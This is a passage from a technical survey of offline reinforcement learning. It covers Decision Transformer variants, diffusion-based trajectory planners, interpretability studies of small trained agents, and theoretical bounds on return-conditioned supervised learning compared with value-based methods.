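Prediction error on held-back data was not a reliable guide to the best settings, although in principle it should make supervised learning easy to tune. In the kitchen tasks, three combinations of network width and dropout had almost the same error on held-back data, but their returns differed by a factor of up to 1.4. Emmons and colleagues therefore recommend tuning by trial runs in the environment, so the method shares the tuning problem of CQL, IQL and TD3+BC.

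### Moving the return out of the sequence

Wang and colleagues tested their argument that only the latest return-to-go matters by building a model called Decoupled DT. Its transformer reads only states and actions. The latest return-to-go $\hat{R}$ then acts on the transformer's output, $h$, through *adaptive layer normalisation*:

$$h' = (1+\gamma(\hat{R}))\odot\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta(\hat{R})$$

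Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $h$, and ⊙ multiplies two lists item by item. Both γ and β are learned linear functions, and this γ is unrelated to the discount factor. The return therefore rescales and shifts every number that the model uses to predict the action.

Across nine locomotion datasets, the average score rose from 75.0 to 82.6. Nearly half of the total gain came from the Hopper medium dataset, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4. In the puzzle game 2048, which has random events and sparse rewards, the two models tied.

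Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing redundant information, but one of their own experiments counts against this. When they blocked a standard Decision Transformer's attention to all the older return tokens, which removes the same information, the average rose by only 0.4. This supports the claim that the older returns are unnecessary, but most of the improvement must come from something else, such as the new way of supplying the latest return. A standard Decision Transformer can learn to ignore its return tokens, whereas the normalisation step applies the return directly to every prediction.

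The same group's *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* proposes a more general model, SlimDT, which can combine the return with the states either before or after the transformer. Like Decoupled DT, it processes a shorter sequence, which reduces attention computation to four-ninths. SlimDT's locomotion scores are identical to Decoupled DT's, including the margins of error, so they don't independently confirm the earlier result.

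The new evidence comes from Adroit, a set of robotic-hand tasks, where SlimDT raised the average from 32.2 to 53.1 when the best of eight variants was chosen for each dataset. The best single variant averaged 48.3, still a large gain. Adaptive layer normalisation worked poorly, and the best variants let the model compare the states with the whole series of returns in the window. The paper's explanation is that Adroit's rewards jump after tiny changes in the hand's position, so past rewards reveal events that are hard to detect from the states. This would be an exception to the rule that only the latest return matters.

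In *DT-JEPA*, Ni, Ni and colleagues (2026) separately tested supplying the return through adaptive layer normalisation. On four simulated robots with new reward functions, this raised a Decision Transformer's average from 66.6 to 68.8, a much smaller gain than Wang and colleagues reported.

Ni and colleagues got a larger improvement by replacing the return altogether. Quite different trajectories can have the same return, so DT-JEPA instead learns to predict a compressed representation of the next part of the trajectory from the recent history, and conditions its actions on that prediction. This stage of training doesn't need rewards. The full system averaged 87.3, but it is neither purely offline nor free of learned values, because it also trains in the environment and uses two value networks trained by bootstrapping. Without guidance from the value networks it averaged 80.4, which suggests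 that much of the gain comes from the richer condition.

### Other sequence models

Other researchers have kept the return-conditioned approach and replaced self-attention. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* includes two of these models in its comparison:

| Model | Main change | Locomotion average | Adroit average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | none | 76.2 | 32.2 |
| SlimDT | return supplied outside the sequence | 82.6 | 53.1 |
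| DC | convolution, which combines nearby steps | 82.2 | 52.5 |
| DHi | no attention | 83.3 | 50.1 |

Three quite different changes lead to nearly the same scores, so none of them can be essential, and neither is self-attention. Convolution may suit locomotion well because the most recent steps contain almost all the relevant information. Wang and colleagues found that a standard Decision Transformer spread its attention widely across the context window in Hopper and HalfCheetah, while Decoupled DT concentrated on recent steps.

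Decision Mamba, which the comparison leaves out, uses a *state-space model*, which compresses the past into a fixed-size summary and updates it at every step. Its computation therefore grows linearly with sequence length, rather than quadratically as in standard attention. This saving matters most for long histories, which standard locomotion tasks don't require.

### Inside trained models

Chen and colleagues examined attention in Key-to-Door, a grid game with three rooms. The agent earns a reward for reaching the door in the last room, but only if it picked up a key in the first. They trained the model to predict returns as well as actions. Its predicted chance of a reward changed during the episode, and in a successful episode its attention concentrated around the moments when the agent picked up the key and reached the door. The transformer had linked the reward to a much earlier event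 without passing values back one step at a time. However, attention weights show only where a model gets information, not how that information affects its actions.

Bloom measured those effects by disabling parts of a network. The model came from his moving-obstacles experiment and had one layer with two attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention operation. Reaching the goal earned a reward of up to 1, depending on speed, and hitting a wall or an obstacle earned −1. The target return changed the agent's behaviour:

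| Target return | Obstacles | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | walks into them | avoids it |
| 0 | avoids them | avoids it |
| 0.9 | avoids them | walks to it |

The program reads the predicted action from the state token's position, so the return token can affect the action only if an attention head copies information from it. Bloom found that a higher return makes this information favour moving forward over turning right. When the square ahead is empty, one head attends to the return token, which favours the forward action. When something is in the way, the head attends to the state token instead, which removes this effect and also suppresses the forward action. When Bloom replaced this head's output with its average value, the agent walked into obstacles even with a target return of 0.9. Disabling the other head made an agent with a target return of −1 enter the goal from above, which it normally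 avoided.

The analysis also explained why early versions of the model learned to avoid the goal as well as obstacles. Bloom had encoded objects as numbers, with 6 for an obstacle and 8 for the goal, so an obstacle's input value was three-quarters of the goal's.

In the three-layer MemoryDT, changing the return token from 0.9 to 0 altered which tokens the others attended to, and the agent walked to the wrong object. Bloom's analysis didn't find the full mechanism. A sequel, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, found a direction in the model's internal representation that distinguishes a key instruction from a ball instruction, wherever the object appears in view. Reversing the model's position along that direction had the same effect as swapping the object in the environment. Adding distracting objects chosen using the same analysis also had this effect, and these objects fooled a second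 model trained on the same data.

None of these studies compares Decision Transformers with value networks, so it is unclear whether Decision Transformers are easier to inspect. They do have some advantages, because methods developed for language models carry over to them and a researcher can change the return token and see what else changes. But Bloom made the first model unusually simple, removed components that complicate analysis, and chose training settings that favoured an interpretable result. He calls its success only weak evidence about larger models.

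Other kinds of agent can be inspected too. Bloom cites earlier work that traced a value function's estimates back to features of the image. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* identified small subnetworks that control memory in that agent, which learns a model of its environment. Value networks also have a practical advantage over a standard Decision Transformer, which outputs only an action. They output a predicted return that an engineer can check against the actual return.

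## Planning with a model of whole trajectories

A Decision Transformer predicts only actions, while *trajectory planners* also predict the states that follow. These planners generate whole candidate trajectories from a learned model, select or steer them by predicted return, and execute the first action. The approach comes from an older technique in control engineering.

### Trajectory optimisation

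Engineers who know the equations of a machine can plan its movements by *trajectory optimisation*. If a function $f$ gives the next state for any state and action, a program can search for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward over the next $T$ steps:

$$a^*_{0:T} = \arg\max_{a_{0:T}} \sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

The program executes only the first action, observes the state the machine actually reaches, and plans again, so each new plan can correct for errors in the previous one. This loop is called *model-predictive control*.

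In offline reinforcement learning, $f$ is unknown, but the log contains many examples of its inputs and outputs, so a network can learn it by supervised learning. Janner (2023), in *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control*, describes the advantages of this approach. A model of $f$ contains no rewards, so it can serve many tasks and can learn from logs without reward labels. An engineer can also check which outcome the model predicted for the action the planner chose. A value function, by contrast, combines the environment's dynamics with the rewards of one task.

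In practice the combination often fails for much the same reason as unprotected Q-learning. Searching for the highest predicted reward favours unfamiliar actions whose results the model overestimates, although here the error is in the predicted state rather than the value. If the log contains no attempt at the stairs, the model might predict that the parcel robot would climb them, and the optimiser would then choose the stairs as the shortest route. Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, compare this to finding *adversarial examples*, inputs designed to make a network fail.

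Errors also accumulate over a long plan. A one-step model uses each predicted state as the input for its next prediction, so a small early mistake can lead to physically impossible states later.

### The Trajectory Transformer

Janner, Li and Levine developed an alternative, the Trajectory Transformer, at the same time as others were developing the Decision Transformer. It learns to predict the logged states, actions, rewards and returns-to-go as one long sequence, with a separate token for each number. In Hopper, a state has 11 numbers and an action has 3, so with the reward and return-to-go, one step takes 16 tokens, compared with 3 in a Decision Transformer.

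The model predicts each token from a fixed vocabulary, as a language model does, so each number first goes into one of 100 bins. *Uniform* bins have equal widths, which preserves distances, but a few extreme values can stretch the range and leave many bins empty. *Quantile* bins each hold 1% of the data, so they are narrow where the data are dense. The two schemes performed similarly except on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, where the model scored 40.8 with uniform bins and 95.0 with quantile bins. The robot's velocities in that dataset cover such a wide range that uniform bins were too coarse to reproduce the expert's movements.

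Training maximises the probability of the recorded tokens:

$$\sum_{t}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(s_t^i \mid s_t^{<i}, \tau_{<t}) + \sum_{j=1}^{M}\log P(a_t^j \mid a_t^{<j}, s_t, \tau_{<t}) + \log P(r_t \mid s_t, a_t, \tau_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $s_t^i$ is the $i$-th of the $N$ numbers in the state, $a_t^j$ is the $j$-th of the $M$ numbers in the action, and $\tau_{<t}$ is everything before step $t$. The return-to-go adds one more term of the same kind. Each prediction depends on the numbers already predicted, so the model can learn, for example, that a knee bends when a hip does.

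On a simulated humanoid, the model's predictions still looked like real trajectories after 100 steps, while a standard ensemble of one-step models stayed accurate for a few dozen steps at most. Access to earlier steps was not the main reason for this advantage, since a version with a one-step window did about as well when the state was complete. The longer window mattered more when the researchers hid half the numbers in each state at random.

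### Beam search

*Beam search* generates text by keeping a fixed number of promising partial sentences, extending each by a word, and keeping the best results. The Trajectory Transformer uses it to plan, extending partial trajectories by whole steps and ranking them by the reward so far plus the predicted return-to-go. By default, it keeps up to 256 candidates and plans 15 steps ahead.

Suppose the parcel robot is in the corridor, and that a side passage there leads to a goods lift, which always earns 9.5. The program keeps two candidates at a time. It samples three possible next steps from the model:

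| Next step | Reward so far | Predicted return-to-go | Total | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on to the landing | −1 | 9 | 8 | yes |
| Enter the side passage | −1 | 9.5 | 8.5 | yes |
| Stay in the corridor | −1 | 8 | 7 | no |

It then extends the two remaining candidates. From the landing, the ramp gives a total of −1 + 10 = 9 and the lift gives −1 + 8 = 7. For the other candidate, the goods lift gives −1 + 9.5 = 8.5. The ramp has the highest total, so the robot drives on to the landing and plans again.

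The ramp at the landing is worth 10, but the landing's estimated return-to-go was 9 because half the operators took the ramp and half took the lift. The model learns its estimates from returns in the log, so they reflect what the behaviour policy achieved from each state, not what the planner could achieve. If the program had kept only one candidate, it would have discarded the landing and never found the ramp. Janner, Li and Levine accept this limitation because the estimates are easy to learn without Bellman updates and the search uses them only as a guide.

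None of the candidates includes the stairs, because the program samples actions from the same model that learned the operators' behaviour and draws each number in an action from the 20 most likely of the 100 bins. This keeps plans close to the data without an explicit penalty for unfamiliar actions. However, picking the best of 256 candidates can still favour those whose rewards the model overestimates.

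The Trajectory Transformer averaged 78.9 on the D4RL locomotion tasks, compared with 77.6 for CQL and 74.7 for the Decision Transformer. Each of its scores comes from only 15 episodes, so its small lead over CQL is weak evidence that it performs better. The planner was designed to work without bootstrapped values, but in AntMaze, where the only reward comes at the goal, the returns in the dataset were too uninformative to guide its search. Janner, Li and Levine replaced those returns with action values that IQL had learned by bootstrapping, and the planner then averaged 84.0, compared with 63.2 for IQL alone.

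### Diffuser

The Trajectory Transformer still separates the model from the search. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, tried to merge the two in Diffuser, which uses the technique behind many image generators. A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise. Training takes a recorded trajectory $\tau^0$, mixes in random noise $\epsilon$, and trains a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict that noise:

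$$\tau^i = \sqrt{c_i}\,\tau^0 + \sqrt{1-c_i}\;\epsilon, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)\rVert^2$$

The constant $c_i$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level $i$ rises. To generate a trajectory, the program starts from pure noise and removes it over 20 rounds for the locomotion tasks and 100 for block stacking.

Diffuser treats a trajectory as a grid, with one column of state and action numbers for each step, and denoises all the columns together. This lets the end of the plan influence its beginning, whereas a program that generates steps in order cannot easily take a destination into account. In each denoising round, Diffuser overwrites the first column with the robot's current state so that the plan starts there. It can fix the last column at a goal in the same way, a technique image editors call *inpainting*.

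To favour high returns, a second network $J$ learns to predict the return of a noisy trajectory. Each round of denoising then moves the plan slightly in the direction that raises $J$:

$$\tau^{i-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu + \eta\,\Sigma\,\nabla J(\mu),\; \Sigma\big)$$

Here μ is the average of the partly denoised plans that the model considers plausible, Σ is the spread around it, and η sets the strength of the steering. The steps approximate sampling from

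$$\tilde{p}(\tau) \;\propto\; p(\tau)\, e^{J(\tau)}$$

which multiplies how likely a trajectory is in the data by a factor that grows with its predicted return. If $J$ wrongly gives a plan by the stairs a return of 13 and the ramp a return of 10, the stairs gain a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. The ramp still wins if the model considers the stairs a thousand times less likely. Stronger steering weakens this protection. Janner, Du and colleagues set η to 0.1 on most tasks but to 0.0001 on Hopper's medium-expert data.

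Diffuser did best in Maze2D, where a simulated ball has to reach a goal hundreds of steps away. It averaged 119.5, compared with 47.0 for IQL. MPPI, a conventional optimiser, scored only 16.2 even though it used the true dynamics, so searching for a distant, isolated reward is hard even without model errors. Diffuser avoids much of that search by fixing the goal and generating a route to it.

On the locomotion tasks, Diffuser averaged 77.5, about the same as CQL. When the researchers used Diffuser as the dynamics model for MPPI, the combination did no better than random. They conclude that Diffuser works because it couples modelling with planning, not because it predicts more accurately.

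### Decision Diffuser

Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, removed the separate return network. Their planner, Decision Diffuser, learns to denoise trajectories given a label $y$, which can be the return. Training hides the label a quarter of the time, so one network learns to predict noise both with and without it. At run time the program exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

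$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, \varnothing, i) + \omega\big(\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, y, i) - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, \varnothing, i)\big)$$

The symbol ∅ stands for a hidden label. If one number in the prediction is 0.2 without the label and 0.5 with it, then ω = 1.5 gives 0.65. This method, called *classifier-free guidance*, moves the prediction further towards a high return than using the label alone would. Ajay and colleagues scaled returns to lie between 0 and 1, asked for a return of 1, and used values of ω from 1.2 to 1.8.

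Decision Diffuser also plans only states. A separate *inverse dynamics* network then predicts the action that leads from the current state to the next planned one. Motor torques are harder to model than positions because they change abruptly from step to step. In a block-pushing task with torque actions, planning states alone succeeded 84.7% of the time, compared with 71.8% for planning states and actions together. With position actions, the two did equally well.

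Decision Diffuser averaged 81.8 on the locomotion tasks and 61 on the kitchen tasks, where CQL scored 51.2. Ajay and colleagues also tested a return-conditioned diffusion model that generated only the current action. On the Hopper medium dataset it scored 54.1, while Decision Diffuser scored 79.3. This suggests that generating future states helped, beyond the use of diffusion itself. The same table lists Diffuser at 58.5, but Janner, Du and colleagues report 74.3 for it on that dataset, so Decision Diffuser's lead over its predecessor may be much smaller than the table shows.

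### Which design choices matter

Neither planner did well on AntMaze. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, report average scores of 13.3 for Diffuser and 3.0 for Decision Diffuser. They trained more than 6,000 diffusion models to find out which design choices matter, and built the best choices into a planner called Diffusion Veteran, which averaged 83.2.

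Lu and colleagues' most surprising result was that guidance is often unnecessary. Diffusion Veteran generates a batch of plans without it and uses a learned critic to pick the best, much as beam search picks among its candidates. The critic learns from returns in the log, without bootstrapping. This method did best in AntMaze and Maze2D, while classifier-free guidance was slightly better in the kitchen tasks. The maze datasets contain many near-optimal trajectories, whereas most of the kitchen data is mediocre. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest that unguided sampling works when good plans are common enough to turn up by chance. They also note that classifier-free guidance keeps its target return fixed while the achievable return changes during the task. A Decision Transformer at least subtracts the rewards it has already received from its target.

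Planning a state for every few steps, instead of every step, helped in almost all cases because the same number of planned states covers more time. Generating only the states and recovering the actions afterwards worked better in AntMaze and the kitchen tasks, but made little difference in Maze2D, where the actions are simple.

On eight of nine datasets, a transformer beat the convolutional network that most earlier planners used. In the kitchen environment, it attended to states about 25 environment steps apart, whether it planned every step or every fourth step. Convolution is less suited to linking states that far apart. One transformer layer was enough only for the simplest maze, but adding more layers did not always help.

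### Planners against direct policies

The usual alternative is a *diffusion policy*, which denoises only the current action and uses a bootstrapped value function to favour better ones. This makes it a value-based method with a diffusion model as its actor. Lu and colleagues found that Diffusion Veteran beat such policies in the mazes and the kitchen, where rewards are sparse and the robot must reach precise goals. The policies did better at locomotion, where the robot is rewarded at every step for moving forwards.

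A newer comparison leaves the planner with less of an advantage. An and Zhou (2026), in *DPDP*, retrained Diffusion Veteran and a diffusion policy with matching noise schedules, and also combined them:

| Tasks | Planner | Diffusion policy | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 83.4 | 88.8 | 84.5 |
| AntMaze | 81.2 | 81.4 | 85.7 |
| Maze2D | 159.5 | 158.2 | 168.9 |

On their own, the two scored almost the same in the mazes. An and Zhou did not test the kitchen tasks, where Lu and colleagues had found the planner's largest advantage, 83.8 to 66.6.

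The combination changes how the planner turns a planned state into an action. Several actions may lead to the same next state $g$, and inverse dynamics normally chooses between them according to how often they occur in the log. An and Zhou replaced those frequencies with the preferences of the value-trained policy, $p_Q$:

$$p(a \mid s, g) \;\propto\; P(g \mid s, a)\; p_Q(a \mid s)$$

The factor $P(g \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action reaches the planned state. An and Zhou argue that the planner needs this help because a high-return plan is only one possible outcome, and may be a lucky one, while an action value averages over the possible outcomes. Most of the AntMaze gain comes from one of the four datasets, where the score rose from 79.5 to 92.8. Scores on the other three rose by 0.6 to 3.4 points.

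### The cost of planning

Planners search before each action, which takes time. Janner, Li and Levine reported that the Trajectory Transformer could take several seconds to choose an action. Decision Diffuser took 1.26 seconds in Hopper with 100 rounds of denoising. Ajay and colleagues cut this to 0.48 seconds with no loss of performance by adding some noise to the previous plan and denoising that, instead of starting from pure noise. Cutting the time further, to 0.06 seconds, reduced performance by nearly 20%.

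Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making*, measured several methods on a laptop processor:

| Method | Locomotion score | Decisions per second | AntMaze score | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 77.5 | 0.23 | 13.3 | 0.03 |
| Decision Diffuser | 81.8 | 16.7 | 3.0 | 11.8 |
| Diffusion Veteran | 83.5 | 7.5 | 83.2 | 0.7 |
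| Diffusion policy (DQL) | 90.5 | 197 | 80.5 | 199 |
| Habi | 89.2 | 1,330 | 80.3 | 908 |

On AntMaze, Diffusion Veteran outscored the diffusion policy by less than three points but took nearly 300 times as long per decision, which is too slow for most robots without faster hardware.

Habi, a method from Lu, Shen and colleagues, moves the planning into training. A small network learns to reproduce a slow planner's actions from the current state alone. At run time it suggests a few actions, and a learned critic picks one. Plain imitation of the planner scored only 61.0 in AntMaze. The critic is important on some tasks. Without it, Habi's score in one large maze fell from 65.2 to 3.8. Other researchers keep the planner but reduce the computation it needs. *Efficient Diffusion Planning with Temporal Diffusion* (2025) does this by changing how the planner denoises.

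### How planners differ from Decision Transformers

A standard Decision Transformer predicts one action per step without comparing alternatives, so it needs much less computation than a planner. A planner predicts future states, so it can compare several possible trajectories before the agent acts.

Predicted states also let an engineer change the objective without retraining the trajectory model. Suppose the building's managers want the parcel robot to avoid the canteen at lunchtime. With Diffuser, the engineer can add a term to $J$ that penalises planned positions near the canteen, although the robot may not follow the plan exactly. With a Decision Transformer, the engineer would have to recompute every return-to-go in the log under the new rewards and retrain the model.

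Diffuser allows this because, as *Simple Hierarchical Planning with Diffusion* (2024) points out, its trajectory model contains no rewards. Janner, Du and colleagues tested this flexibility by moving the Maze2D goal at the start of every episode. Diffuser averaged 129.4 without retraining, while a version of IQL trained to reach arbitrary goals averaged 16.9. They also used one Diffuser model for three block-stacking tasks, changing only the guidance. It averaged 54.4, where 100 is perfect, while CQL averaged 8.1.

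When Decision Diffuser conditions on return, it learns what a high return looks like under the rewards in its training data. Adapting it to new rewards would require new labels and more training, as it would for a Decision Transformer.

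## What conditioning on a return computes

A standard Decision Transformer doesn't search or learn values, so it relies on the target return to improve on the operators. With unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit them perfectly, training would produce a single policy for each target, which can be derived using Bayes' rule.

### The ideal policy

Training teaches the model how often the operators chose action $a$ among the recorded cases with state $s$ and a given return-to-go. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write β for the behaviour policy, $P_\beta$ for probabilities in the data it produces, and $f(s)$ for the target return in state $s$. The ideal policy is then

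$$\pi_f(a\mid s) = P_\beta(a \mid s, f(s)) = \beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(f(s)\mid s,a)}{P_\beta(f(s)\mid s)}$$

The first factor, $\beta(a\mid s)$, is how often the operators took the action in that state. The numerator is how often they reached the target after taking it, and the denominator is how often they reached the target from that state overall. The policy therefore favours actions that made the target more likely than usual. For a Decision Transformer, the "state" includes the window of history.

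Suppose the parcel robot can leave the front desk by a main corridor or a back corridor. Each takes the same time and leads to its own landing with a ramp and a lift, and nothing in the building is random. Operators who took the main corridor usually went on to use the lift, for a return of 6, while those who took the back corridor usually used the ramp, for a return of 8. With a target of 8, the formula gives:

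| First action | Operators' choice | Trips that then achieved 8 | Product | Policy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 90% | 5% | 0.045 | 1/3 |
| Back corridor | 10% | 90% | 0.090 | 2/3 |

The products add up to 0.135, the overall probability of a return of 8, and dividing by this gives the last column.

A value-based method compares expected returns instead. The operators averaged 6.1 after the main corridor and 7.8 after the back corridor, so a method that ranked actions by these averages would always choose the back corridor. The Bellman update would give both corridors a value of 8, because the robot can take the ramp from either landing.

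The return-conditioned policy also earns 8 every time, even though it takes the main corridor on a third of its trips. When it reaches a landing, its target is 10, and only the ramp ever produced a return-to-go of 10. Over a whole episode in a deterministic environment, the policy therefore imitates only the recorded trajectories that achieved the target return, in proportion to how often they occurred.

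If the only outcomes are success (1) and failure (0), the probability of success after an action is also the action's expected return under the behaviour policy. The formula then multiplies the probability that the operators chose the action by the action's value, whereas a value-based method would use the value alone. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) analyses this relationship for outcome-conditioned imitation in general. It shows that existing methods do not necessarily improve on the policy that produced the data, although a simple modification guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

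### How close the policy comes to its target

Brandfonbrener and colleagues' first theorem still supposes unlimited data and a perfect fit. It makes three assumptions:

1. Return coverage: from every starting state, the behaviour policy achieves the target return with probability at least $\alpha_f$.
2. Near-determinism: at every step, the state and action fix the reward and the next state, except with probability at most ε. The starting state can still be random.
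3. Consistent targets: after a reward of $r$, the next target is lower by $r$, so $f(s) = f(s') + r$. The subtraction in the execution loop guarantees this.

If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and an episode has $H$ steps, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \;\le\; \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f} + 2\right)H^2$$

Here $s_1$ is the starting state and $J(\pi_f)$ is the policy's expected return, so the left side is the average shortfall from the target. In a fully deterministic environment, ε is 0 and the policy achieves its target exactly. If the target is also the best possible return from each starting state, the policy is optimal. But the user must know that return in advance, and the behaviour policy must sometimes achieve it.

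The bound weakens quickly as randomness increases. With 10 steps, a return coverage of 10% and an ε of 0.001, the policy could fall short by up to 1.2 points out of a possible 10. With an ε of 0.01, the bound is 12 points, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum return.

The proof first replaces the environment with a deterministic version. Over $H$ steps, the chance that the real environment departs from this version is at most $\varepsilon H$, and a departure lowers the return by at most $H$ points. The replacement therefore adds at most $\varepsilon H^2$ to the shortfall.

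The proof then multiplies the policy's action probabilities across the episode. In a deterministic environment, the probability of achieving the target after taking action $a$ equals the probability of achieving the next target from the next state, so if the targets are consistent, the numerator at each step cancels the denominator at the following step. The product reduces to the operators' probability of choosing the whole sequence of actions, divided by the probability of the initial target. Sequences that miss the target get a probability of zero.

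With a little randomness, the terms don't cancel exactly. Each step leaves an error of up to ε divided by the target's probability, $\alpha_f$, plus another ε for the chance that the robot lands in an unexpected state. Since an error can lose up to $H$ points, the $H$ steps together add $\varepsilon(1/\alpha_f + 1)H^2$, which completes the bound. The division by $\alpha_f$ matters most when the operators rarely achieved the target, because luck may then explain many of their successes.

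Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, also find that near-determinism matters. They study methods that repeatedly gather new data and retrain, and they treat the Decision Transformer as essentially one round of this process. They prove that these methods come close to optimal behaviour when the environment is close enough to deterministic. But in some random environments, a tiny change in the transition probabilities can change performance abruptly. Their analysis covers finite environments and leaves out errors from limited data or imperfect networks.

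The first theorem also fits some benchmarks poorly. It requires the exact target return to have a positive probability, but when returns vary continuously, as in the locomotion tasks, any exact value can have zero probability. In practice the network has to generalise from trajectories with similar returns.

### Learning from a finite dataset

A second theorem from Brandfonbrener and colleagues bounds how much worse the trained policy $\hat\pi_f$ can be than the ideal one:

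$$J(\pi_f) - J(\hat\pi_f) \;\le\; H^2\,\sqrt{2L}\;\cdot\;\frac{C_f}{\alpha_f}$$

$L$ is the model's average prediction error over the states and returns in the data, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. $C_f$ bounds how many times more often the ideal policy visits any state than the behaviour policy does. The return coverage $\alpha_f$ must now hold in every state, not only at the start.

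$C_f$ and $\alpha_f$ appear because training and use weight the examples differently. The training error averages over every recorded return, but at run time only the target matters. If 2% of the recordings from a state achieved the target, the model's error on those could be 50 times its average error. $\alpha_f$ accounts for this, and $C_f$ makes the same correction for states that the policy visits more often than the operators did. The square root comes from converting the KL divergence into a difference in action probabilities. The factor $H^2$ arises because mistakes compound, as in behaviour cloning.

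As the number of trajectories $N$ grows, the part of the bound that comes from limited data shrinks in proportion to $1/N^{1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. For comparison, Brandfonbrener and colleagues cite *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which analyses a value-based method. The ideal form of that method needs only four times as much data to halve the same part of its bound, but no one can run that form efficiently. The practical form needs 32 times as much. The bounds for return conditioning and the practical value-based method may not be the best possible, so we can't tell from these rates which approach learns faster.

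Filtered behaviour cloning has almost the same guarantee as return conditioning, but it learns only from the trajectories it keeps. A return-conditioned policy can also learn from the trajectories that filtering discards, though it may need a larger network to do so. The parcel robot's slow trips, for example, still contain information about steering.

### When good trajectories are exponentially rare

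The most serious term in these bounds is $1/\alpha_f$, because return coverage can shrink exponentially as episodes get longer, even in a deterministic environment. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a player first enters the left or right room. Pressing a button then earns 1 point per step in the left room and half a point per step in the right, and any other action ends the scoring. The best strategy is to go left and keep pressing.

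The recorded players chose each room half the time. At each step they pressed the button 10% of the time in the left room and 50% of the time in the right room. To earn $k$ points, a player needs $k$ presses in a row in the left room, which has probability $0.1^k$, or $2k$ in a row in the right room, which has probability $0.25^k$. About 1 in 1,000 left-room players scored at least 3 points, compared with 1 in 64 right-room players. A policy conditioned on exactly 3 points would therefore enter the right room about 90% of the time.

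The policy is more likely to choose the left room than the right only when the target return is above the most the right room can yield, about $H/2$ points. At most one recorded game in $10^{H/2}$ scores that high. With $H = 20$ steps, the dataset would need around 10 billion games to include one.

Dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation behind the Bellman update, needs far less data. About 5% of the recorded games contain a button press in the left room, so a hundred games would probably include several such presses. Each press earns a point and leaves the player in the same room. From these records, the Bellman update can add up the points available over the remaining steps, even if no player ever pressed the button twice.

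Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the same problem in a simulation where a point moves around a plane. The dataset held 100 random walks of 400 steps that drifted towards one corner, while the goal was in the centre. They scored the walks in three ways:

| Reward | Effect on the data | Return-conditioned policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, −1 in a ring around it | positive returns are very rare | never reached a positive return |
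| 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | any positive return means the walk reached the goal | struggled |
| 1 at the goal, fading with distance | most returns carry some information | did well, but below IQL |

The movements in the data were the same each time, so the differences came from how well the returns identified useful behaviour.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute the exponential data requirement to learning from whole trajectories instead of single steps. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that having only one score per trajectory does not in itself cause the problem. Their value-based algorithm receives each trajectory's total score but no individual rewards. It estimates rewards that add up to the recorded totals, then uses them to learn pessimistic action values. If the data cover the best policy's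 states and actions, the number of trajectories it needs grows only with the fourth power of the episode length. The exponential requirement in the button game therefore comes from conditioning on the whole return. However, if a trajectory scores 1 only when every step succeeds, the number of trajectories any offline method needs may grow exponentially with episode length.

### What value-based methods need instead

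Value-based methods can work without complete good trajectories, but they usually need stronger assumptions about the network. The standard theory makes two assumptions about the functions the network can represent. *Realizability* means that they include the correct action values. *Bellman completeness* means that if the network can represent some set of values, it can also represent the result of applying the Bellman update to them. Without completeness, each update may be only approximate, and the errors can build up.

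Supervised learning needs only a condition like realizability, which is easier to meet with a larger network. A larger network doesn't necessarily help with completeness, because it can represent more value functions and must then represent the update of each one. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that adding a single function to a complete set can make it incomplete. Zanette (2022), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, describes completeness as unlikely to hold in practice but seemingly necessary.

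*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves that return conditioning can have an advantage because it does not require Bellman completeness. The paper constructs a family of deterministic environments in which the correct value of each action falls in a straight line from state to state and then levels off at zero. A network with two hidden units can represent these values, but the rewards zigzag between odd and even states. If the network starts by predicting zero everywhere, its first Bellman target is the reward function, so completeness requires it to represent the zigzag. Each hidden unit can add only one bend, so the network's width must grow in proportion to the number of states. A return-conditioned policy needs only 16 hidden units, however many states there are.

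In simulations of ten such environments, the 16-unit return-conditioned policy was always optimal. Q-learning never did better than a policy that took the same action in every state, even with hundreds of hidden units. The theorem gives only a minimum width for Q-learning, so these failures may have another cause. The conditions also suited return conditioning, because three-quarters of the trajectories came from the optimal policy and Zhou and colleagues set the target to the exact optimal return.

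Zhou and colleagues found a similar difference in a maze where the data included optimal trajectories. Across five network widths, return conditioning averaged between 90 and 113 points, while CQL averaged between 12 and 38. They attribute the difference to the lack of completeness, but this comparison doesn't rule out other weaknesses in CQL.

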